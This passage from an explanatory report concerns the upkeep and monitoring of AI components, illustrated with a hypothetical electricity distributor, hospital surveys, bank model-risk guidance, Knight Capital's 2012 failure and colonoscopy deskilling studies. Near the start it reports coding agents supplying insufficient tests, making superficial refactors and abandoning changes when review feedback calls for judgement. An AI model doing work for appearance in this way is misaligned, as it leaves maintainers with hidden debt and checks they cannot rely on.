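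Other studies found problems in the kinds of work maintenance involves. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites research in which AI-written code had on average 63% more *code smells* (signs of poor structure). When agents restructured existing code, they mostly made superficial changes, such as adding annotations. The tests they supplied with a change were often insufficient, so somebody had to add more later. Agents also tended to abandon a change when reviewers' feedback was a matter of judgement. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) traced the debt from 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 projects and concluded that the tools create hidden maintenance work and need stronger quality checks.

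These results are more useful as a warning than as a forecast. The Cursor study ended in August 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so many probably had nobody assigned to check quality. He and colleagues expect that companies with compulsory reviews and dedicated testers might avoid much of the damage. They also note that the complexity score was designed for code that people write and read. If agents do all future work on a program, code that is hard for people to follow may do less harm than the score implies.

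He and colleagues recommend that teams increase checking in line with output. For example, a team can require more tests as it adds more code, or stop adding features for a week when complexity passes a limit. They also suggest that the tools could slow down at that point. The distributor could apply this limit to its own code today, but would have to ask the supplier of its crew scheduler to do the same.

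### Review, understanding and shared mistakes

If agents write most of the code, deciding whether to trust it becomes the slowest step. Suppose a change to the forecaster used to take an engineer four hours to write and a colleague one hour to review. If an agent writes the change and review still takes an hour, the human time falls from five hours to one. But if the reviewer needs two hours to understand code that no colleague can explain, and another hour to correct it, the human time falls only to three hours. The company still saves 40% of the time, but all the remaining time goes to review and correction. A reviewer with ten such changes waiting will be tempted to approve them after a quick look.

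Reviewers also need to know why the code is the way it is. Liu and colleagues found that the developers who introduced a debt were usually the ones who removed it, at least for missing tests, poor design and unfinished features. They presumably remembered what they had meant to do. When an agent writes the code, there may be nobody who remembers. Another agent can later explain what the code does, often very well, but if a standby threshold of 90 MW was chosen in a conversation with the control room, that agent can only guess at the reason. The company can reduce this problem by keeping the instructions it gave the agent and requiring a short note of the reasons for every change.

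Without such records, the distributor could end up in the situation Cunningham feared, with a program that no one can master. This matters when an outage also cuts off the agent, or when the agent's repair fails and an engineer has to take over, though it may not matter on an ordinary day, when an agent can fix whatever breaks.

When reviewers are scarce, a second agent can check the first agent's fixes. This works well if the two make different mistakes. Suppose 5% of the first agent's fixes are wrong and the checker misses 10% of the wrong ones. Then 0.5% of all fixes are both wrong and approved. But if half of the wrong fixes come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the checker misses all of that half and 10% of the rest. The share of all fixes that are wrong and approved is then 2.5% + 0.25% = 2.75%, more than five times as high.

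The two agents are likely to share a misunderstanding when they read the same information. Suppose the new metering system has begun to store average loads in the column for peaks, and nobody has updated the documentation. One agent may retrain the forecaster on that column, and the other may test the new model on the same column and approve it. A checker model from a different developer might not help, because it would read the same documentation. An engineer who compared the column with one substation's own meter would find the mistake in a few minutes.

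The best tasks to hand over are therefore those with an independent way to check the result. An agent can safely remove an old workaround if a good set of tests, written by someone else, covers what the workaround did. A change to what counts as a high-risk transformer is harder to check, because the outcome may take years to appear.

### Agentic technical debt

Agents that do maintenance also need maintaining. To account for this, Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) define two terms in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*. *Agentic technical debt* is the liability that builds up when people take shortcuts in designing and governing an agent, such as leaving it with conflicting instructions or undocumented tools. *Stochastic tax* is the recurring cost of keeping an agent's behaviour within acceptable limits, because it may act differently each time it gets the same request.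 A company can clear the debt by tidying up the instructions and documenting the tools. It can lower the tax but probably not eliminate it, so even a well-built agent needs monitoring.

Hydari and colleagues score each kind of debt from 0 (well controlled) to 1 (severe). The score *d* changes from one period to the next as follows, within those limits:

*d*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − φ*R*)*d*ₜ + α*XQ*(1 − *G*) + ζ*VE*.

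The first term is the old debt left after repayment, where *R* is the repayment effort. The second is new debt from the company's own changes. It grows with the pressure to make changes (*X*) and the share of them that are shortcuts (*Q*), and shrinks as governance (*G*), such as testing and clear ownership, improves. The third is debt from outside the company, which depends on how much the supplier's platform changes (*V*) and how exposed the company is to those changes (*E*). The Greek letters set the strength of each effect.

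Suppose the distributor has an agent that investigates monitoring alarms, and the agent's debt score is 0.40. Each month the engineers repay 10% of the debt, their own changes add 0.04, and the supplier's changes add another 0.04. Next month's score is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. If these rates hold, the score will settle at 0.08/0.10 = 0.80. If the engineers stopped taking shortcuts, it would still settle at 0.40 because the supplier's changes would keep adding debt. It would also settle at 0.40 if the engineers kept taking shortcuts but repaid 20% of the debt each month.

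These numbers are invented, and the model's parameters are assumptions. Hydari and colleagues illustrate the model with a simulated accounts-payable department, which can show how the equation behaves but not how fast debt grows in a real company. A team would have to score its own debt, and two teams might score the same agent differently. The model is more useful for identifying what to watch than for forecasting debt.

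The tax is easier to measure. Hydari and colleagues add up eight kinds of cost, including testing, monitoring, repeated attempts, cases that people have to take over, and retesting after a supplier's change, then divide the total by the number of completed tasks. Suppose the distributor's agent handles 500 alarms a month, and the company spends $300 on the model, $900 on staff who look at the cases the agent is unsure about, and $300 on retesting. The total is $1,500, or $3 an alarm. An engineer who took ten minutes over each alarm at $150 an hour would cost $25 an alarm, so the agent would save $11,000 a month.

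None of the eight costs covers mistakes that nobody notices. If the agent dismisses one real fault a month that an engineer would have caught, and the resulting damage costs $11,000, the saving is gone. To detect such mistakes, the company has to pay an engineer to recheck a random sample of the alarms the agent dismissed. Rechecking 50 a month would cost $1,250, nearly as much as everything else the company spends on the agent.

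## Whether staff and budgets keep pace as components accumulate

A utility can afford $1,250 a month to recheck one agent's work. But as it adds AI components, it needs similar checks on all of them, and its staff also have to deal with how the components affect one another. If this work grows faster than the team, staff will take longer and longer to get to each problem.

### A simple model of the backlog

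The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose the distributor has five engineers maintaining its AI components, and together they can resolve ten issues a week. An issue is anything that needs their attention, such as a drift alarm, a supplier's retirement notice or a summary that left out a fault. Each component produces 0.2 issues a week, or one every five weeks. Each connected pair of components produces another 0.01 a week, or about one every two years. For example, a corrected forecast might disrupt the crew scheduler.

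If every component is connected to every other, *n* components form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the weekly load is

λ = 0.2*n* + 0.01 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

If issues arrive at random, take a random amount of work, and the whole team works on one at a time, then by a standard result in queueing theory the mean time from an issue's arrival to its resolution is 1/(μ − λ) weeks. μ is the number of issues the team can resolve in a week, which is ten, and λ is the average number that arrive in a week.

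| Components | Issues a week from single components | Issues a week from pairs | Total load | Mean time to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 2.45 | 0.13 weeks |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.90 | 5.90 | 0.24 weeks |
| 25 | 5.0 | 3.00 | 8.00 | 0.5 weeks |
| 28 | 5.6 | 3.78 | 9.38 | 1.6 weeks |
| 29 | 5.8 | 4.06 | 9.86 | 7.1 weeks |
| 30 | 6.0 | 4.35 | 10.35 | Grows without limit |

A company with 29 components has 45% more components than one with 20, but takes about 29 times as long to resolve an issue. If the components were not connected, the load would not reach ten issues a week until the company had 50 of them.

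The delay rises so steeply because the team runs out of spare capacity. With 20 components, it can handle another 4.1 issues a week, so it soon catches up after a bad week. With 29, it can handle only 0.14 more a week and would need about 71 weeks to clear ten extra issues.

The seven-week figure is a long-run average. A company that started with an empty list would take years to reach it, so in practice the difference between 29 and 30 components is smaller than it looks in the table. Because the delays build up slowly, each month's could also be mistaken for bad luck.

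Isolating components from one another reduces the load substantially. If the distributor divides 30 components into three groups of ten with no connections between groups, 300 of the 435 pairs disappear. The load falls from 10.35 to 7.35, and the mean time to resolution is about 0.4 weeks. But the distributor should keep its engineers in one team. Splitting them into three teams, each able to resolve a third as many issues, would triple the mean time to about 1.1 weeks, because one team could be idle while another had a queue.

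### What the result depends on

The assumption that every component is connected to every other matters most. If each is connected to only three others, the load grows in proportion to the number of components, and the team can maintain 46 instead of 29. The distributor's forecaster feeds two other models directly, which suggests the smaller number of connections is more realistic.

Components can also be connected without exchanging outputs. The new metering system, for example, affected every model trained on its records. Such problems arrive together, but the formula assumes they arrive independently. Ten issues on one Monday cause longer delays than ten spread over a week, so the formula underestimates the delays in these cases.

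The model also includes only the issues that somebody notices. Suppose the company with 29 components cuts back on checks and stops noticing half of its issues. The load falls to 4.93 a week, and the mean time to resolution falls from seven weeks to about a day and a half. A manager who looked only at the backlog would think the team had improved, so the manager also needs to know how thoroughly the company checks for issues.

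Staff would probably not let the list grow for years. They would close alarms after a quick glance or stop reading the language model's summaries, so the overload would lead to less thorough work rather than a long queue. False alarms at the rate in the earlier hospital example would add 0.1 issues a week per component. If each took as long as a real issue, the limit would fall from 29 components to 24.

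In the model, the team stays at five engineers. Doubling the team raises the limit to only 46 components, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of components. AI agents could add capacity more cheaply, though each agent is another component to maintain. How the engineers divide the work matters less. If each took a separate issue, the mean time with 20 components would be about half a week instead of a quarter of a week, but with 29 it would still be a little over seven weeks.

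### What practitioners say gets in the way

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has gathered practitioners' views on the obstacles to this work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Participants included staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

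One barrier they identified was "scaling human-driven monitoring alongside rapid rollouts". When an organization gives a system to more users or installs it at more sites, the same people have more output to review. Participants asked how human reviewers should share the work with AI judges. They also found it difficult to keep up with suppliers who add features to existing products, since somebody has to work out how to monitor each feature before staff start using it.

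Several participants also said that thorough monitoring is expensive, particularly when it needs a person in the loop or when an agent carries out long tasks, and that some organizations may avoid monitoring for this reason. Others had trouble hiring experts or training existing staff. One participant warned that an organization with too few experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence" because nobody there would know what to monitor.

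Monitoring does not get much cheaper with scale. Participants said that each use needs its own measures, which makes it hard for an organization with 30 components to build one monitoring platform for all of them. At the distributor, the checks on the demand forecasts are no use for the fault summaries. A shared platform could still handle common tasks such as storing logs and sending alarms to the right person.

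Rao and colleagues show which obstacles practitioners talk about, but not how much each one matters. They did not count staff, hours or unresolved issues. People who attend a workshop on monitoring also probably take it more seriously than most. Their report focuses on generative AI, which is harder to check than a demand forecast.

### How many hospitals check their models

The best figures on what organizations do come from US hospitals, which the American Hospital Association regularly surveys about their use of IT. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from more than 2,400 hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, they found that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had used their own data to check the models for accuracy, and 44% had used it to check for bias.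 Hospitals that used models to predict risks to inpatients were more likely to run these checks, which suggests that hospitals focus on the models whose mistakes could do the most harm.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, compared these answers with the next year's. The share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Among those hospitals, the share that had checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that had checked them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. In 2024, 58% evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after putting them into service, and about 20% did so for only some or a few.

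Checking and AI use both increased in the same year, though the improvement in checking was uneven. These results suggest that checking does not always fall behind as AI spreads.

| Hospitals that use predictive AI | Checked accuracy, 2023 | Checked accuracy, 2024 | Checked bias, 2024 | Monitored after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
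| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 63% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Uses the leading records supplier | 69% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another records supplier | 53% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The percentages count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. The gap in accuracy checks between independent hospitals and members of a system widened from 22 to 35 percentage points. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, so the small fall in their rate may be due to chance, but there is no sign that they were catching up.

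Lack of money is probably one reason some hospitals don't run their own evaluations. Healthcare Dive reports that financial resources could help them do so. IHI's working group of health organizations similarly reports that most health systems don't yet have the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring, and that most rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a review from October 2026, also identifies a shortage of people trained in AI and high staff turnover, but notes that the studies it covers don't prove that a lack of capacity causes the other gaps in hospitals' governance of AI.

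Pooling is another likely reason. Suppose a hospital has one analyst who can resolve two issues a week, and 1.5 issues arrive each week. By the queue formula, the mean time to resolution is two weeks. If ten such hospitals belong to one system and share their ten analysts, who still work on separate issues, the mean time falls to about four days. Each analyst's average workload stays the same, but an idle analyst can help a hospital with a backlog. An independent hospital could get some of this benefit by sharing an analyst with its neighbours.

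Each hospital's chief executive was asked to pass the survey to the person who knew most about its health IT, typically the chief information officer. In 2024, 15% of these respondents did not know whether their hospital had checked its models for accuracy, 21% did not know whether it had checked them for bias, and 18% did not know whether it had monitored them. Since 82% said their hospital had checked at least a few models for accuracy, only about 3% can have said it had checked none. Most hospitals that did not report checking for accuracy were therefore ones where the respondent did not know.

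Almost three quarters of hospitals named more than one group or person as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Two thirds had a committee for predictive AI, while only 41% named IT staff. A committee can decide that a model needs checking, but staff still need time to check it.

All of this is self-reported, and about half of the invited hospitals did not respond. The survey did not define how thorough a check had to be, so a hospital that checked a sepsis model against one month of records could give the same answer as one that checked it against five years of records from every ward.

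The job has grown since then. In the newest survey, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, most often to draft notes from recordings of appointments. Use of generative AI built into the records system nearly doubled in one year, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. They report that generative AI use more than doubled, but they compare the 32% with the 77%, which also counts generative AI outside the records system.

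Hospitals that used AI applied it to an average of 9.4 of the survey's 16 purposes. At the rates in the invented model, nine fully connected components would produce 2.16 issues a week, slightly more than the lone analyst could resolve. But one product can serve several purposes, and a small hospital probably uses AI for fewer purposes than average.

Richwine and colleagues do not report how many hospitals checked these newer systems, so the latest figures on checking cover only predictive AI in 2024. Generative AI also seems to be reaching hospitals with less capacity to check it. Critical access hospitals were about eight percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but for generative AI the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. These hospitals may see drafting notes as low-risk, although an omission from a note can do the same harm as one from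 the distributor's fault summaries.

### Banks and their model inventories

Chang and colleagues compare hospitals' overlapping committees with how banks divide responsibility among staff who use models, risk managers and internal auditors. Banks have long supervised many models at once. US regulators published advice on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. In 2011 they issued general guidance on models, best known as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

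On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced it with the guidance in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It describes practices that would suit most organizations with a lot of AI components:

- **An inventory** of the models in use or under development, with enough information to understand the risks of each one and of all of them together.
- **Validation**, usually before first use, which examines a model's design and compares its outputs with what really happened.
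- **Effective challenge**, meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get it changed.
- **Ranking by materiality**, which depends on how much business a model affects and what the bank uses it for.

The requirement for standing is easy to overlook. An engineer at the distributor may have the skill to see that the fault-risk model is failing and the independence to say so, but her warning will achieve little if the planners can ignore it.

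Ranking models by importance makes the largest difference to staffing. Suppose a bank has 600 models, each validation takes one person six weeks, and a validator works 45 weeks a year. Validating every model every year would take 80 people. If the bank validates the 100 most important models every year, the next 200 every three years, and only monitors the other 300, it needs about 22. Under the 2026 guidance, the bank can treat a model as immaterial if it tracks the model's performance and any conditions that would make the model important. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) notes that the 2011 guidance did not explain how to rank models.

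Ranking a bank's models one at a time can understate the risk of a model that makes no important decisions itself but supplies an input to five models that do. The regulators therefore advise banks to assess risk in aggregate as well, including dependencies among models and shared data or assumptions. These dependencies correspond to the pairs in the backlog model, and someone still has to map them. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets, from its definition of a model, so the distributor's purchasing team would not need to list its spreadsheet in the inventory.

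*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says its guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance does not cover generative AI or agents, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. It sets no enforceable standards, so examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to withdraw other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks.

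In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. The framework mainly concerns generative AI and agents. Under it, a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, whatever the technology, so a simple program that can start payments may need closer supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. But the OCC adds that the framework does not imply that a bank must add up its AI risk across the organization. Examiners therefore have less reason to ask how agents interact than how older models do, although agents' interactions may be harder to predict.

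According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework does not create supervisory expectations for banks. Examiners can use it to decide what to ask, but it does not require banks to hire anyone.

Banks seem to find the older approach workable. In October 2025 their trade group CBA (2025) asked for clearer guidance, partly to remove barriers to AI, but still called the existing version an effective foundation. This is useful evidence because a trade group has reason to complain about a burden on its members. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (Orrick, 2026) says that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on that version.

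But it does not show that validators keep up with their work. Banks rarely publish how many models each validator covers or how many validations are overdue. A useful indicator would be the number of models in service without a completed validation. The 2026 guidance allows banks to use such models when a business need is urgent, provided they take extra care, for example by limiting the model's use. A few such models are to be expected, but a number that rises every quarter would mean the bank is adding models faster than its staff can check them.

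### Legal duties to monitor

As of December 2026, only some organizations have a legal duty to monitor their AI, and the duties differ in scope. New York's utilities have to report on their AI twice a year, as described earlier. Federal agencies have a broader duty, which Rao and colleagues trace to memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office. The memorandum, issued in April 2025, gave agencies a year to put safeguards in place, including continuing monitoring, for "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's rights or safety. The duty covers the agencies' own systems, not those of the hospitals, banks and utilities they regulate.

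Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water.

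These duties were set to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for systems of this kind, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, a European utility can't yet rely on the Act to get monitoring data from its suppliers and would have to ask for it in its contracts.

The US Food and Drug Administration allows the manufacturer of an AI medical device to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application. The plan is optional and binds the manufacturer, not the hospital. It could add to a hospital's work, because a device that changes more often needs more local checks.

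None of these measures supplies money or staff to the organization that has to do the monitoring. Only Congress can appropriate funds, so a memorandum from the budget office can't provide them. A utility may be able to recover the cost of monitoring from its customers if its regulator agrees. Richwine and colleagues suggest that a federal programme for rural health care could help small hospitals build their capacity for AI, but a hospital could spend that money on new tools instead of on checking the ones it has.

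An unfunded duty can therefore slow repairs. Suppose the distributor has 25 components and its engineers start spending a tenth of their time on reports for regulators. They can now resolve nine issues a week instead of ten, and the mean time to resolution doubles from half a week to a week. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that compliance had become "incredibly burdensome" and that approval to study a system in use could take months. But a legal duty also gives a manager a good argument for hiring another engineer, and an inventory written for a regulator can help the engineers find undocumented connections.

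### Why budgets favour new systems

Managers can't easily see the cost of upkeep when they approve a new component. In the backlog model, the distributor's first component adds 0.2 issues a week. The 30th adds 0.49 because it also forms a pair with each of the 29 existing components. If each issue takes 20 hours of an engineer's time at $150 an hour, the 30th component costs about $76,000 a year to maintain. About $31,000 of that comes from the component itself and $45,000 from its effects on the others. If a department expects the component to save $60,000 a year and counts only the component's own upkeep, it will think the component is worthwhile, but the company as a whole will lose money.

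Companies also add engineers one full-time post at a time. The 30th component takes about a quarter of one engineer's time, which is too little to justify a new post, so the company asks the existing team to absorb it. It may do the same for the 31st and 32nd. Each decision looks reasonable, but by the time the company advertises a job, the team has a backlog, and the new engineer needs months to learn how the components fit together.

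The benefits of upkeep are harder to demonstrate than those of a new system. A manager who introduces a fault-risk model can show the board a ranked list of transformers, but one who pays for a year of checks on the model may have only a good year to show, which might have happened anyway. PG&E could neglect its transmission lines for years because most of them stayed up. The case for spending on upkeep is weaker still when staff, like the airport's janitors, cope with a system's failures without recording the work.

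Accounting rules can also favor buying AI systems over paying people to check them. US regulators usually let a privately owned utility earn a return on the money it invests in equipment, but only recover what it spends on day-to-day operations. If the utility can count a new AI system as an investment, its shareholders profit from the purchase but not from the salaries of the people who check it.

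Suppliers have little reason to correct the imbalance. Participants in the NIST workshops said developers need customers to want monitoring features, or nobody will pay for them. They also described pressure to release products quickly, even for uses where mistakes are serious. A buyer who compares two crew schedulers on price and features will probably choose the cheaper one, and may learn only later that it keeps no record of its past schedules.

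A new system may be worth the money if it replaces three old models and so reduces the maintenance load, or if it saves enough to pay for its own upkeep several times over. Engineers would also waste time if they monitored a model that suggests meeting times as closely as one that ranks transformers. IHI recommends closer monitoring for tools that carry more risk. The problem arises when the people who approve a system never see the full cost of maintaining it.

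The distributor could make that cost visible by requiring every proposal to state how many hours of upkeep the component will need each year, who will do the work, and which existing components it will affect. It could then charge those hours, including time spent on interactions with other components, to the department that wants the component. The estimates would be rough at first, but the distributor could compare them with the hours its engineers record and correct them each year.

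A charge would also give departments a reason to describe a new model as an update to an old one, or to use an unapproved chatbot. The company could reduce this temptation by making the first few hours free and keeping the form short. It would also need to protect the upkeep budget, since a manager short of money in November can cut back on maintenance checks and see no effect before the end of the year.

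## Fallback, rollback and removal

A company that finds a failing component can stop it, restore an earlier version (*rollback*), keep the service running without it (*fallback*), or remove it permanently. A serious failure may require all four in turn, and each depends on things the company must have kept beforehand.

| Step | What the organization must already have |
|---|---|
| Stop the component | A switch that works, a rule for when to use it, and someone on duty with the authority to do so |
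| Restore an earlier version | The old model, its settings and data, and surrounding systems that still work with it |
| Run the service another way | A simpler program or trained people, up-to-date information, and spare capacity |
| Remove the component | A list of everything that depends on it, a substitute for what users still need, and an archive |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it lacked several of these. The failure involved no machine learning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explained it in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

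Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

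In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange scheme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its *flag*, a marker that tells the router which function to run. A technician did not install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had the counter that tracked filled orders, so it kept sending orders that it had already filled.

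In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw shares build up in one account, but their monitoring tool didn't display the account's $2 million limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

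Knight's engineers searched for the fault while the router was still sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case.

### When to stop

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the router kept running, so its engineers could have disconnected it before diagnosing the fault, though engineers naturally want to understand a fault before they act. Knight had an automatic cut-off for some of one trading group's strategies, but none for the router.

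A company can set a stopping rule in advance. Suppose it costs the distributor $2,000 an hour to run without its crew scheduler, because planners dispatch crews more slowly, and $20,000 an hour to follow a faulty one. Stopping then costs less on average if the chance of a fault exceeds 10%, so an operator who waits until she is sure will usually wait too long. She shouldn't have to do this calculation at three in the morning or wake a manager for permission, and she needs to know that nobody will blame her for stopping a scheduler that turns out to be working correctly.

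Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. Failures that develop within seconds are too fast for any operator to handle, so they need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they should not build the process.

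### Restoring an earlier version

Undoing the latest change is a reasonable first response to a fault, but it made Knight's problem worse because the engineers restored the old software without restoring the conditions in which it had been safe. The old code had presumably caused no trouble in July because no orders carried the flag. By 1 August, orders did carry it, and the old code interpreted the flag by its old meaning.

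AI components adapt to one another through training, so rolling back one can make another fail. Suppose a distributor has corrected a demand forecaster that used to forecast 10 MW too low, and the supplier has retrained the crew scheduler to match. Then the corrected forecaster develops a fault, and the engineers restore the old one. Its forecasts are too low again, so the retrained scheduler fails to call standby crews on most of the days that need them. The distributor should have rolled back the forecaster and scheduler together.

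A change in the data can cause the same problem. For example, an older fault-risk model will misread equipment condition if field crews have changed their rating scale since the model was last in service.

The distributor therefore needs to store complete releases, each with the model, the code that prepares its inputs, its thresholds or prompt, and a note of which versions of other components ran alongside it. The engineers also need the training data in case the old version has the same fault and they have to train another. Before they switch, they can run last week's data through the old version to see whether it still gives sensible answers. The distributor can't restore a rented model this way once the supplier has retired it.

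Rollback also leaves the faulty version's output in place. If the language model omitted corroded connectors from its summaries for three weeks, those summaries are still in the maintenance records after the engineers restore the earlier version. Someone has to regenerate them from the crews' original reports, or the next fault-risk model will learn from the faulty ones.

### Why people may be unable to take over

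If no earlier version is good enough, the company needs a fallback. For the demand forecaster, a short program could take the load at the same hour a week earlier and adjust it for temperature. For the fault summaries, control-room operators could read the full reports. At 90 reports a day and eight minutes each, that is 12 hours of reading a day, or one and a half extra people. A company that cut its control-room staff after introducing the model won't have enough people to do this.

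The people also need to know how to do the work. Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice that people need when it fails. The argument has five premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. Manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves an industrial process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots in both directions. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice.
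3. Knowledge fades too. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute.
4. Someone who has not been controlling a process doesn't know its current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An emergency allows no such time.
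5. People take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than in normal operation.

The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Watching the system doesn't keep operators ready either, because even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

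The argument applies more strongly to some of the distributor's staff than to others. A control-room operator may have minutes to act, while a planner drawing up an inspection list without the fault-risk model may have a week, and can look things up and ask colleagues. Bainbridge accepted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. But the planner still needs to know which transformers are worth worrying about, and that knowledge may be lost when the last colleague who made such lists leaves.

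Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. Operators can learn the basic behaviour of a process on a primitive simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should also cover general strategies for solving problems.

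### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best known study of whether AI erodes a skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The system was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after its arrival. In the roughly three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

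The study was observational, so other changes could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The centre with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, so its earlier rate may have been partly luck.

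In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was lower than their unaided rate before AI arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. The lower rate suggests that the patients or the pace of work may have changed, as well as the doctors.

The speed of the fall is also puzzling. To rule out ordinary changes over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, the doctors were unlikely to lose a skill so quickly. Reduced attention seems more likely, and the researchers suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the doctors might recover faster than if they had lost the skill.

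A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. A moderate loss among the experienced doctors is still possible, because the confidence interval extends down to a detection rate of about 23%. AI also made no clear difference to their detection rate while they were using it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

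A letter to a medical journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), describes a Japanese study in which doctors' unaided detection kept improving over three years. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) concludes that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is, and recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with and without it. A hospital could use these measurements to check whether its own doctors were losing the skill.

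### Skills that may not be worth keeping

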